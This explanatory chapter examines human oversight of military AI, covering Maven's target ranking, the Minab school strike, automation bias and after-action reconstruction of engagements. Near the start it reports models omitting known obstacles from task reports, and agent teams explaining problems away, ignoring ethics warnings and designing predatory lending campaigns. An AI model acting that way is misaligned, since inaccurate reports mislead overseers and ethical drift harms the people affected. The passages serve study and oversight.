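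Reports written after the work can be incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when they reported on a task. A report on a drone mission might leave out a failed link.

### When several agents share the work

Dividing a job among several language-model agents creates a further gap, because each agent may explain only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting proposals and two programming tasks, one of which was to write software that prioritises patients with possible sepsis. The teams behaved less safely, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in groups of people. Agents in teams were less likely to check for failures of the whole system,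 and when a problem came up they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

More capable models were not clearly better or worse. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a document of safety requirements. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending, but a team of agents designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas. The team scored 0.8 out of 1 for business results and 0.35 for ethics, while the single agent scored 0.1 and 1.0. Specialised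 agents in the team concentrated on their own calculations, and agents that did not consider ethics ignored messages from those that did.

These results do not transfer directly to a drone controller that runs an auction or averages headings, because such a controller does not explain problems away. But designers can create a similar gap when they divide the software into separate programs. One program might detect vehicles, another assign drones to them and a third plan the routes, while no program compares the targets with the positions of friendly vehicles. After a wrong strike, each program's log could contain an accurate account of its own step, with no record in any log that the comparison was missing.

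## What does a command staff understand when AI ranks its options?

A command staff, the officers who plan, monitor and direct a force, works mostly from a shared map and lists of what to attack, with which weapons and in what order. Software now does much of the compiling. A staff may have hours where a drone operator has seconds, but it may also have to judge hundreds of targets in that time, mostly from records that other people made.

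The best evidence on how command staffs work with AI-ranked options in war comes from the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The strikes used conventional aircraft and missiles rather than teams of drones, and many details of the staff work come from anonymous officials.

### One screen for the whole battle

The main software in that campaign was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone video for possible targets. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources on one map (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* puts the number of data inputs at more than 150.

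Suppose an officer wants to attack Iran's radar stations. Maven can list them and rank them by strategic importance. When the officer clicks on one, the software identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it and proposes a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions. After the strike, Maven can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. He told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Maven had more than 50,000 users and served everyone from operators in the field to the president (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

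Klare reports that Maven incorporated Anthropic's language model, Claude, in late 2024, and that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it gathers data and proposes or ranks options for a human to decide on. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, even if software suggested the coordinates. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, similarly distinguishes AI that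 supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. With decision support, a person can always say no, but this matters only if they know enough to have a reason to.

### What a ranked list leaves out

Before a target appears at the top of a list, someone records what the site is. Software then matches newer reports to that record, filters the sites by the officer's criteria, scores them, and pairs each with a unit and a weapon. If the original record is wrong, the recommendation can be bad even if every later step works perfectly.

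The scoring also involves choices that the officer may not see. Neither Klare nor Stanley gives Maven's formula, so this example is invented:

| Target | Importance (out of 10) | Confidence that it is what the record states | Rank by importance | Rank by importance × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command post | 9 | 60% | 1 | 3 (score 5.4) |
| Radar station | 7 | 95% | 2 | 1 (score 6.7) |
| Missile depot | 6 | 98% | 3 | 2 (score 5.9) |

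The command post ranks as either the best target or the worst, depending on whether the formula accounts for uncertainty. An officer who sees only the ranking cannot tell which formula produced it. Showing the confidence figures would help, but a figure of 95% may be based on an image that is several years old.

Somebody also has to decide what "important" means. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that such systems mainly generate as many high-value targets as possible and do not address whether striking more of them leads to victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November.

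### How much time was there for review?

The published figures imply a very high pace, particularly on the first day:

| Period | Reported targets struck | Average time between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| A 96-hour period | 2,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds |

The first figure comes from The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer. The second comes from a sworn declaration by Stanley, and the third comes from the White House.

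These intervals do not show how long each review took, because many people can check targets at once and a staff can prepare a list before the first strike. If checking one target took half an hour, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people, which a large headquarters could manage. At five minutes per target, 11 people could do it in one shift. So the pace alone does not prove that the review was superficial. That depends on how many people did it, how long they spent and what evidence they had.

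Officials' descriptions of the time saved don't settle this either. In the same statement to Congress, Stanley says that Maven and a related data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. The seconds presumably refer to what the software does, such as searching data or matching weapons to targets, and the hours to a process that includes people. The difference matters for review because nobody can check a target properly in a few seconds.

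Officials have consistently said that humans make the decision. Cooper said that humans have the final say on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America reported. But these statements do not include how many people reviewed the targets, how many minutes they spent on each, or how often they rejected one. The rejection rate would be especially useful. If officers had removed 50 of the first 1,000 targets, that would be good evidence that they were checking the list, whereas a rate near zero could mean either that the list was excellent or that officers approved it with little review.

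### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

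The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval base. A wall appeared between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted structures and a football field.

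According to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, a US intelligence analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. In March, a person familiar with the preliminary findings said Central Command had taken the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The data was probably outdated about the building's use rather than its location, so a missile could hit exactly the point its planners chose and still hit a school.

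The accounts are not fully consistent. The New York Times found that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when the football field was already visible in commercial images. The officials' images may have been somewhat older, or they may have shown the school without a label.

#### Was AI to blame?

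In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error behind the school strike in Iran, and they blamed human error in wartime. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. But according to Klare's article, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately.

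Bloomberg's later investigation, based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials, complicates the March answer. Before the attack, staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's report, some people at Central Command expected the software to identify outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was responsible for data quality.

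Both answers can be true. The record was wrong years before Maven processed it, and The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not show AI decided by itself to attack a school. But if staff believed the software was checking for old data when it was not, they had a reason to check less themselves. In that case, the error in the record was human, and relying too much on the software was one of the reasons nobody caught it.

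More time might not have been enough to catch the error, because the wrong image and the wrong database entry agreed with each other. Semafor notes that the old records gave reviewers little reason to question the site's military label unless they compared past and present satellite photos. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists were the people most likely to bring different evidence. They map where civilians live and gather, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon had cut these teams, and officials told Bloomberg that none of their members reviewed the Minab site. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it said it had already found some anomalies. That suggests software can help with the check that staff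 wrongly thought it was doing, though one anonymous remark is little evidence of how many errors it misses.

#### The missing report

All of this is provisional, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that the later delay arose because failures going back years had to be examined. In July, AP (2026) noted that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article from October, cites officials who said the report had been nearly complete for several months, and sources who said advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold it back until after the elections. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to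 announce. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, after the elections on 3 November. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force their release.

### Why people stop checking

The behavior the officials describe at Central Command resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Patriot crews showed it in 2003. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not report it. Staff who assumed the data were current because Maven gave no warning would have made an error of omission.

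In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students carried out a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid and some with only the instruments, which were always accurate. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid gave advice that the instruments showed was wrong, students followed it in about 65% of cases. They were not pilots, but they had correct information in front of them, which the reviewers of the Minab target may have lacked.

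Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military version of the problem in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers also asked participants about their knowledge of AI and experience with it.

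People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds in a headquarters, a short introduction to an AI tool could make officers rely on it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Training may also reach only a small share of users. According to Stanley's statement, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, has more than 1.2 million users, and just over 30,000 personnel have received training through it. That is about one in 40, though many of the others may have learned elsewhere, and the figure does not cover Maven.

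The participants were members of the public, no lives were at stake, and no commander was waiting for a decision. Officers know more about aircraft and may take more care. But they also work under time pressure and may have approved hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one, which could easily make the bias worse.

Suppose one military site in 200 is converted to civilian use each year and nobody updates its record. After seven years, 3.4% of the records are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 targets on a list depend on records of that age and the rest are correct, three or four targets are civilian sites. An officer who approves the whole list without reading it is right about more than 99.5% of the targets. A careful colleague who checks all 1,000 reaches the same answer on nearly every target but takes longer, so in their daily work, checking seems to both of them a waste of time.

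### Ten plans in eight seconds

The strongest published figures in favour of AI planning tools come from the US Air Force's DASH exercises (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in 2025. Battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks, worked through simulated problems with and without AI tools.

Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said after one trial that the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans were completely workable. The Air Force later reported better results, with the best software producing workable and tactically valid plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people, who took about 19 minutes.

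The second comparison somewhat favors the machines because it sets the best software against human performance in general. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and it undermines the assumption that a slow human plan is a careful one. A staff gains little from deliberating for 19 minutes if the resulting plan has an even chance of being unworkable.

Ten plans also take longer to check than three. If an officer spends 90 seconds on each, ten take 15 minutes, and the whole process is hardly faster than planning by hand. The software therefore saves most of that time only if the officer checks just one or two plans, which means trusting its ranking. If each plan independently has a 97% chance of being workable, there is a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) that at least one of the ten is not.

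The test of whether a plan is "workable" is also narrow. It covers, for instance, whether the aircraft can reach the target with a suitable weapon, but a planning exercise normally assumes that the target has been correctly identified. The plan to strike Minab would probably have passed this test, since the missile reached its target.

### Time to think, or a formality?

Supporters argue that these tools take over work that people do badly and free officers to use their judgement. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because there were too few analysts. Software that reads this information could prevent mistakes if some of it showed that a target was wrong. Speed itself can also protect people. In an example from Brennan, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the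 time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning that arrives half an hour late may get a crew killed, which is a worse risk than a detour after a false alarm.

In target selection, by contrast, accuracy matters more than speed, since a strike can often wait a few hours but hitting a school is never acceptable. The claim that AI frees officers to think also needs evidence of how they use the time saved, which neither the DASH figures nor Stanley's provide. A headquarters can use that time to examine each target more closely or to strike more targets. Bloomberg reported that on the first day of the campaign against Iran, its scale and speed left staff with less time to finalise targets.

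Critics' most specific evidence about short reviews comes from Gaza, where Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, marked people as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that one intelligence officer had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine every target independently. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony and may not be typical, but it shows how a human can be in the loop for every strike and contribute almost nothing. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

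Witnesses at a hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists documents on both decision support and autonomous weapons, including Abraham's article on Lavender and a New York Times report about a drone "guided entirely by A.I." that killed three Ukrainians. A rule that a human must approve every strike would address the drone but not Lavender, a decision-support system with which a human already approved strikes.

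The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university and a governance institute. None was a serving defence official, so the official reply has to come from statements made elsewhere. Cooper has said that humans make the final decision, and Stanley that Maven's developers build tools to amplify human judgement. Both statements address the fear that a machine will decide alone, but not the witnesses' point that a human can formally make a decision without exercising real judgement.

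The same month, three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate Minab and a second case. In the second, US forces reportedly aborted an interdiction operation because an intelligence report contained false AI-generated information. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House bill would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI that recommends or plans strikes.

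Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, thinks that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. He told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. A headquarters could also test its reviewers before a war by hiding 20 known civilian sites in an exercise list of 1,000 targets and counting how many they remove. The more they remove, the more their approval means, and if they remove only two, requiring another signature won't help much.

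## How is an engagement reconstructed afterwards?

People who review an engagement have days to work out what the operator had to understand in seconds, and they can compare records that nobody had on one screen at the time. But they can use only the surviving records made by the machines and people involved. Accounts of the second Patriot shootdown in 2003 still differ on what the software was tracking.

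### What has to be on record

| Record | What reviewers need it for | Common reason for losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Checking whether the software misread the scene | Too large to send, so it stays on the machine and burns with it |
| Tracks as displayed | Showing what the operator could have known | The system stores the tracks but not the screen, or overwrites them with later corrections |
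| Messages between machines | Finding out which machine assigned a target | A link fails, so one log shows a message leaving and no log shows it arriving |
| Versions of the software, models and databases, with their settings | Rerunning the same decision | An update after the engagement replaces them |
| Operator inputs | Separating orders from the machines' own choices | The software logs only the final order, not what the operator opened or cancelled |
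| Voice | Learning what people meant and believed | Nobody records talk in the room, or the recorder has its own clock |

An attack drone normally destroys its records when it hits something, so reviewers depend on what it sent beforehand and on the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. According to Ukrainian officials and experts, operators had sent it to that station, and onboard software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target in the last part of the flight. The drone then failed to get around a building.

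*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that researchers examined a computer module of the kind these drones carry and found terrain images and code listing the categories of objects to attack. The recognition code was also still readable. Such code shows what a drone could attack, but to learn why it turned towards a particular object, investigators would also need the camera images and the software's scores from the last few seconds. The researchers were lucky that the module's contents were not encrypted. A force that wants to recover data from its own wrecked drones without helping the enemy can encrypt the records and keep the key at base.

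The drones can also send their most useful records before those records are lost. If 20 drones each recorded video at 5 megabits a second, sending all of it would take 100 megabits a second, a heavy load for a battlefield radio network. If each drone instead sent a 50-byte note of its current target, the rule that applied and the software's confidence ten times a second, all 20 would need only 80 kilobits a second. The US Defense Department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its methods. Broadly, this means recording what happens inside the software as well as what the vehicle does.

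Old versions of databases also need to be saved, including those with errors, such as the targeting database that still listed the school in Minab as a military site. If someone corrects the entry without keeping a copy of the old version, rerunning the system will no longer produce the strike recommendation, and reviewers may look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Putting the logs on one clock

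Suppose a scout drone and a missile launcher are defending a base, and a jet approaches at 300 m/s. The scout's software changes the jet's label from "unknown" to "hostile", and the launcher fires 0.15 seconds later. The jet was friendly. The launcher's clock is correct, but the scout's is 0.2 seconds fast.

| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Scout labels the jet hostile | 10.00 s | 10.20 s |
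| Launcher fires | 10.15 s | 10.15 s |

When reviewers merge the two logs, the launcher appears to fire 0.05 seconds before the label changes. They would look for a fault in the launcher, although it followed its rules and the scout made the mistake.

The clock error also misplaces the jet by 300 m/s × 0.2 s = 60 m. If a second jet is flying 60 m behind the first, the scout's reports about the first jet will fit the second one perfectly.

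So the first job is to align the clocks. If the two machines exchanged messages, their logs contain what is needed. The launcher sends a message at t₁ and receives the reply at t₄, both by its own clock. The scout receives the message at t₂ and replies at t₃, both by its own. The scout's clock is then ahead by

offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

With t₁ = 5.000, t₂ = 5.210, t₃ = 5.230 and t₄ = 5.040, this gives (0.210 + 0.190) / 2 = 0.200 seconds. The travel times cancel out if they are the same in both directions. Here the two messages spent a total of 0.02 seconds in transit, so however unequal their travel times were, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.01 seconds, in which the jet travels 3 m.

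Clocks also drift. One that gains 20 microseconds every second is 0.072 seconds further ahead after an hour, which adds another 22 m. Reviewers therefore need message exchanges from the beginning and the end of a mission. If two machines never exchanged messages, reviewers can look for an event that both recorded, such as a flash captured by both machines' cameras.

### Where things were, and what people could see

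Next, reviewers match the objects across the logs. The live system had to solve the same data association problem, but reviewers also know what happened later. If two aircraft crossed paths and one answered an IFF query ten seconds afterwards, reviewers can follow its track back to the crossing and may be able to tell which was which.

Later reports also improve the estimated paths. A live filter can use only the reports received so far, but reviewers can run one filter forwards through the log and another backwards, then combine their estimates. If the forward filter puts the jet at 1,000 m and the backward filter puts it at 1,030 m, each with an independent error of 40 m (one standard deviation), the combined estimate is 1,015 m with an error of 28 m.

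Combining all the reports gives the best estimate of where the jet was, but nobody had that estimate during the engagement. To reconstruct what an operator saw at a given moment, reviewers have to leave out every report that had not yet arrived. Suppose that a radar received the jet's correct IFF reply at 9.5 seconds, but a slow link delivered it to the operator's screen at 10.6 seconds, and the operator launched in between. A replay ordered by measurement time shows a friendly jet at launch, which makes the operator look reckless, while a replay ordered by arrival time shows the jet still marked hostile. Each report therefore needs two timestamps, one for when the sensor made the measurement and one for when the result reached the screen.

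A more direct solution is to save enough data to replay the operators' screens. *NSWCPD Engineers Create Remote Data Toolset to Revolutionize Fleet Support* (Infanti, 2026) describes a US Navy tool that does this for the machinery controls of Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. A sailor selects up to 48 hours of data and sends it ashore, where engineers can replay the ship's console screens, pausing or rewinding to examine alarms and what the operators did. Several destroyers have the tool, and the Navy says it can cut a week's investigation to a day. It covers propulsion, electrical power and damage control, but not weapons.

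### Changing one thing at a time

Once reviewers have the timeline and the views, they can rerun the engagement in a simulation to look for causes. They should first run it with nothing changed, because if the simulation doesn't reproduce what happened, they have little reason to believe what it predicts when something changes. If the software makes random choices, reviewers need to run the simulation many times and compare how often each result occurs.

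Then they change one input at a time, as in the earlier example of the six drones that turned back. This test can miss a cause when there were two. Suppose that two scouts had both labelled the jet hostile, and that the launcher needed only one such label:

| Rerun | Scout 1's label | Scout 2's label | Launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Hostile | Hostile | Fires |
| Correct scout 1 only | Friendly | Hostile | Fires |
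| Correct scout 2 only | Hostile | Friendly | Fires |
| Correct both | Friendly | Friendly | Holds fire |

If reviewers change only one of the two labels at a time, neither seems to have mattered, so they have to change both together to find the problem. They can't try every combination in a larger case, since 20 yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so somebody has to choose which combinations to test.

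A simulation also depends on guesses about how everyone else would have responded. If the launcher had not fired, the jet might have turned, or the operator might have fired by hand. The rerun relies on more guesses as it moves away from the recorded events, so it is better evidence about the next second than about the next minute.

### Debriefing real crews

Air forces have long spent far more time on the debriefing than on the fight. At the exercise described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red Flag With a Difference*, the daily debriefing took hours and covered every shot and mistake in front of the pilots' peers.

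Instruments on the aircraft supply much of the record. *Integrating the Live and Virtual Environments for Development and Training* (Locke, 2022) describes the newest US equipment, the Tactical Combat Training System Increment II, which can bring simulators and computer-generated forces into a live exercise. Super Hornets from a carrier air wing first trained with it at Naval Air Station Fallon in January 2026. According to NAVAIR's *Advancing the fight*, the system captures and analyses training data much faster than before and has supported demonstrations simulating weapon effects in real time. The opposing side can also carry instruments in an exercise, but in a real engagement reviewers have to estimate the enemy's path from their own side's sensors.

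After each engagement in the Red Sea, US Navy ships and aircraft sent in a "storyboard" of what had happened from their point of view, together with data from radars, other sensors and combat systems, according to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024). Specialists from the Navy, Johns Hopkins and Lockheed Martin then searched the data for changes in enemy behaviour, better radar settings and possible software fixes.

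Having both the storyboard and the data matters because they can disagree. The Vincennes recordings showed the aircraft climbing, but many of the crew remembered it descending. Admiral James Kilby recalled that, early in his career, ships mailed their Aegis tapes away and waited months for the analysis, by which time the crew could generally no longer remember exactly what they had done. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired In Ongoing Red Sea* reports that the first analysis in the Red Sea took about 40 days and later ones about 48 hours. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) says that the Navy used the process 55 times in 15 months.

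Explaining an accident can take much longer than processing the data from it. After the Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet in December 2024, the Navy started three investigations, and it published its findings a year later. The 48-hour figure covers getting useful data back to a ship. The investigators also had to establish what people believed, what they had been trained to do and who could have stopped the second shot.

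### The after-action review, for soldiers and for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training. A leader guides the group through what was meant to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. The method has since spread to medicine and firefighting, and an analysis of 61 studies found a moderate practical benefit.

In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna, Burnett and colleagues at Oregon State University (2021) adapted the after-action review for a person who has to decide when to rely on an AI agent. They used an agent that played a custom StarCraft II game in which two sides buy troops in two lanes and try to destroy each other's bases. Before a decision, the reviewer says what should happen. The reviewer then watches, describes what happened and suggests why, and only afterwards sees part of the agent's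 calculation. Finally, the reviewer says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.

In the first study, 11 students reviewed about every third decision in a game. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, and only one found the process unhelpful. These responses show that the students liked the method, but they don't show that the students found more mistakes with it.

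The better evidence comes from Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They randomly assigned 65 people, who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI course, to work with or without the review questions. Everyone saw the same explanation of the agent's reasoning, which contained ten known bugs spread over two decisions. In one bug, the agent expected two soldiers of a certain type to appear even though the side had only one building that could produce them. People could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each decision.

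| Average per person | With the review method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The paper's summary says that people with the method were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an average odds ratio, and the share of bugs they found was about three times as high. They still missed three-quarters of the bugs, and about four in five of their reports were wrong. They also answered extra questions, could label the problems and had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another, so it is unclear which part of the method helped.

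The number of decisions also makes an engagement hard to reconstruct. If 20 drones each make one decision a second for a minute, they make 1,200 decisions. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 200 hours.

Later work has tried to make the review easier for teams of people and machines. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025) present a review tool and experimental platform, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for a person and an AI agent who build a house together in the game Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can replay video from both points of view and from above, and ask GPT-4 questions about the agent's log. GPT-4's answers may be unreliable, since Gu and colleagues cite a study by Sobrín-Hidalgo and others in which a language model's explanations of robot logs were clear but not consistently accurate.

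### Which agent failed, and at which step?

A model that could pick out the few decisions worth reviewing would save most of those 200 hours. Researchers have tested whether models can do this for teams of language-model agents that answer questions using tools such as web search and file readers. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 such systems in a benchmark called Who&When. For each of 184 failures, human experts named the agent responsible and the "decisive" step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

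People found this hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before they discussed the doubtful cases.

In 2025, the best method averaged 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step. By October 2026, newer models did much better, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found. In this table, each figure is the best result from any model or method in that row, so one row can combine several:

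| Correct answers | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 54% | 26% | 55% | 9% |
| Models tested in October 2026 | 67% | 52% | 82% | 39% |

The short logs have about nine steps and the long ones have 29 on average. The two studies did not use identical tests, and the 2026 percentages are consistent with a set of only 28 long logs, in which 39% would be 11 correct answers. The improvement is still large, and stronger models have come out since. But a tool that finds the right step in four out of ten long logs is useful for choosing where to look first, not for deciding who was to blame.

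Models may be more useful across many missions than on any single one. In the 2025 study, their accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell to nearly zero in logs of 93 to 130 steps. But when the researchers totaled the results for one five-agent system, all three methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. A drone unit could use such totals to find which piece of its software causes the most failures, even if it couldn't trust the result for a single strike.

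The models may also contain more information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the best way of asking the model directly found it in 14%. Training such a classifier requires past failures with known causes, which a new machine team won't have.

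With all of these scores, each failure is assumed to have one culprit. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers could extend the approach to several agents, several steps or a chain of causes. The two scouts are an example of why they should. Under Who&When's definition, everything after the corrected step is assumed to go right too. If scout 1 mislabelled the jet 0.1 seconds before scout 2 did, correcting scout 1 means that scout 2 also gets the label right and the launch is prevented, but correcting scout 2 leaves scout 1's false label in place. Scout 1 therefore gets all the blame for a mistake that both made. If scout 1's clock is 0.2 seconds fast, the two mistakes appear in the log in reverse order, and scout 2 gets all the blame instead.

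The agents in the benchmark at least take turns, so the order of their steps is certain. Drones act at the same time.

### How a reconstruction can mislead

A finished replay usually looks more certain than the evidence behind it. Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h sends two position reports, ten seconds and 200 m apart. A replay joins them with a straight line, but in ten seconds the drone could have flown 278 m and strayed up to ½ × √(278² − 200²), or about 97 m, to either side. If a friendly post stood 80 m from the line, the drone could have flown right over it and the records wouldn't show it. Smoothing causes a similar error when it flattens a sharp turn that may have been the operator's reason for acting.

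Reviewers can draw the reports as solid points and the gap as a shaded area. The closest test of this idea, the experiment by Boggess and colleagues described earlier, used written explanations rather than maps. People answered more questions correctly when the explanations included the uncertain conditions.

Even an unbroken recording can be mislabelled. Forsal's *Ukraiński operator zestrzelił amerykański dron! Potem to jeszcze opublikował* describes a video that spread online as an example of a successful interception. The operator thought the target was a Russian V2U, but it was a Switchblade 600, an attack drone that the United States had supplied to Ukraine. An archive that stored the video under the operator's description would have recorded the loss of a Ukrainian drone as a successful interception. Reviewers should store the operator's identification of the object separately from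 their own later one.

The complete overhead map causes a different problem, because nobody had it during the engagement. A reviewer who starts with it may find it hard to imagine the operator's partial view. Showing the reviewer the operator's screen before the complete map would presumably help. The Navy's console playback makes this practical for ships' machinery, but the published benefit is faster investigations rather than fairer conclusions.

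Knowing the result also changes how people judge the decision. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known historical conflict and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Khanna and colleagues told all their participants in advance that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems, which may be one reason for the many false reports.

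The after-action review for AI asks reviewers for a prediction before they see each decision, which should reduce hindsight bias. However, both groups in the experiment made predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions helped. This would be easy to test directly by giving half of the reviewers a recording that stops just before the launch and asking what they would do, while showing the other half the crash first.

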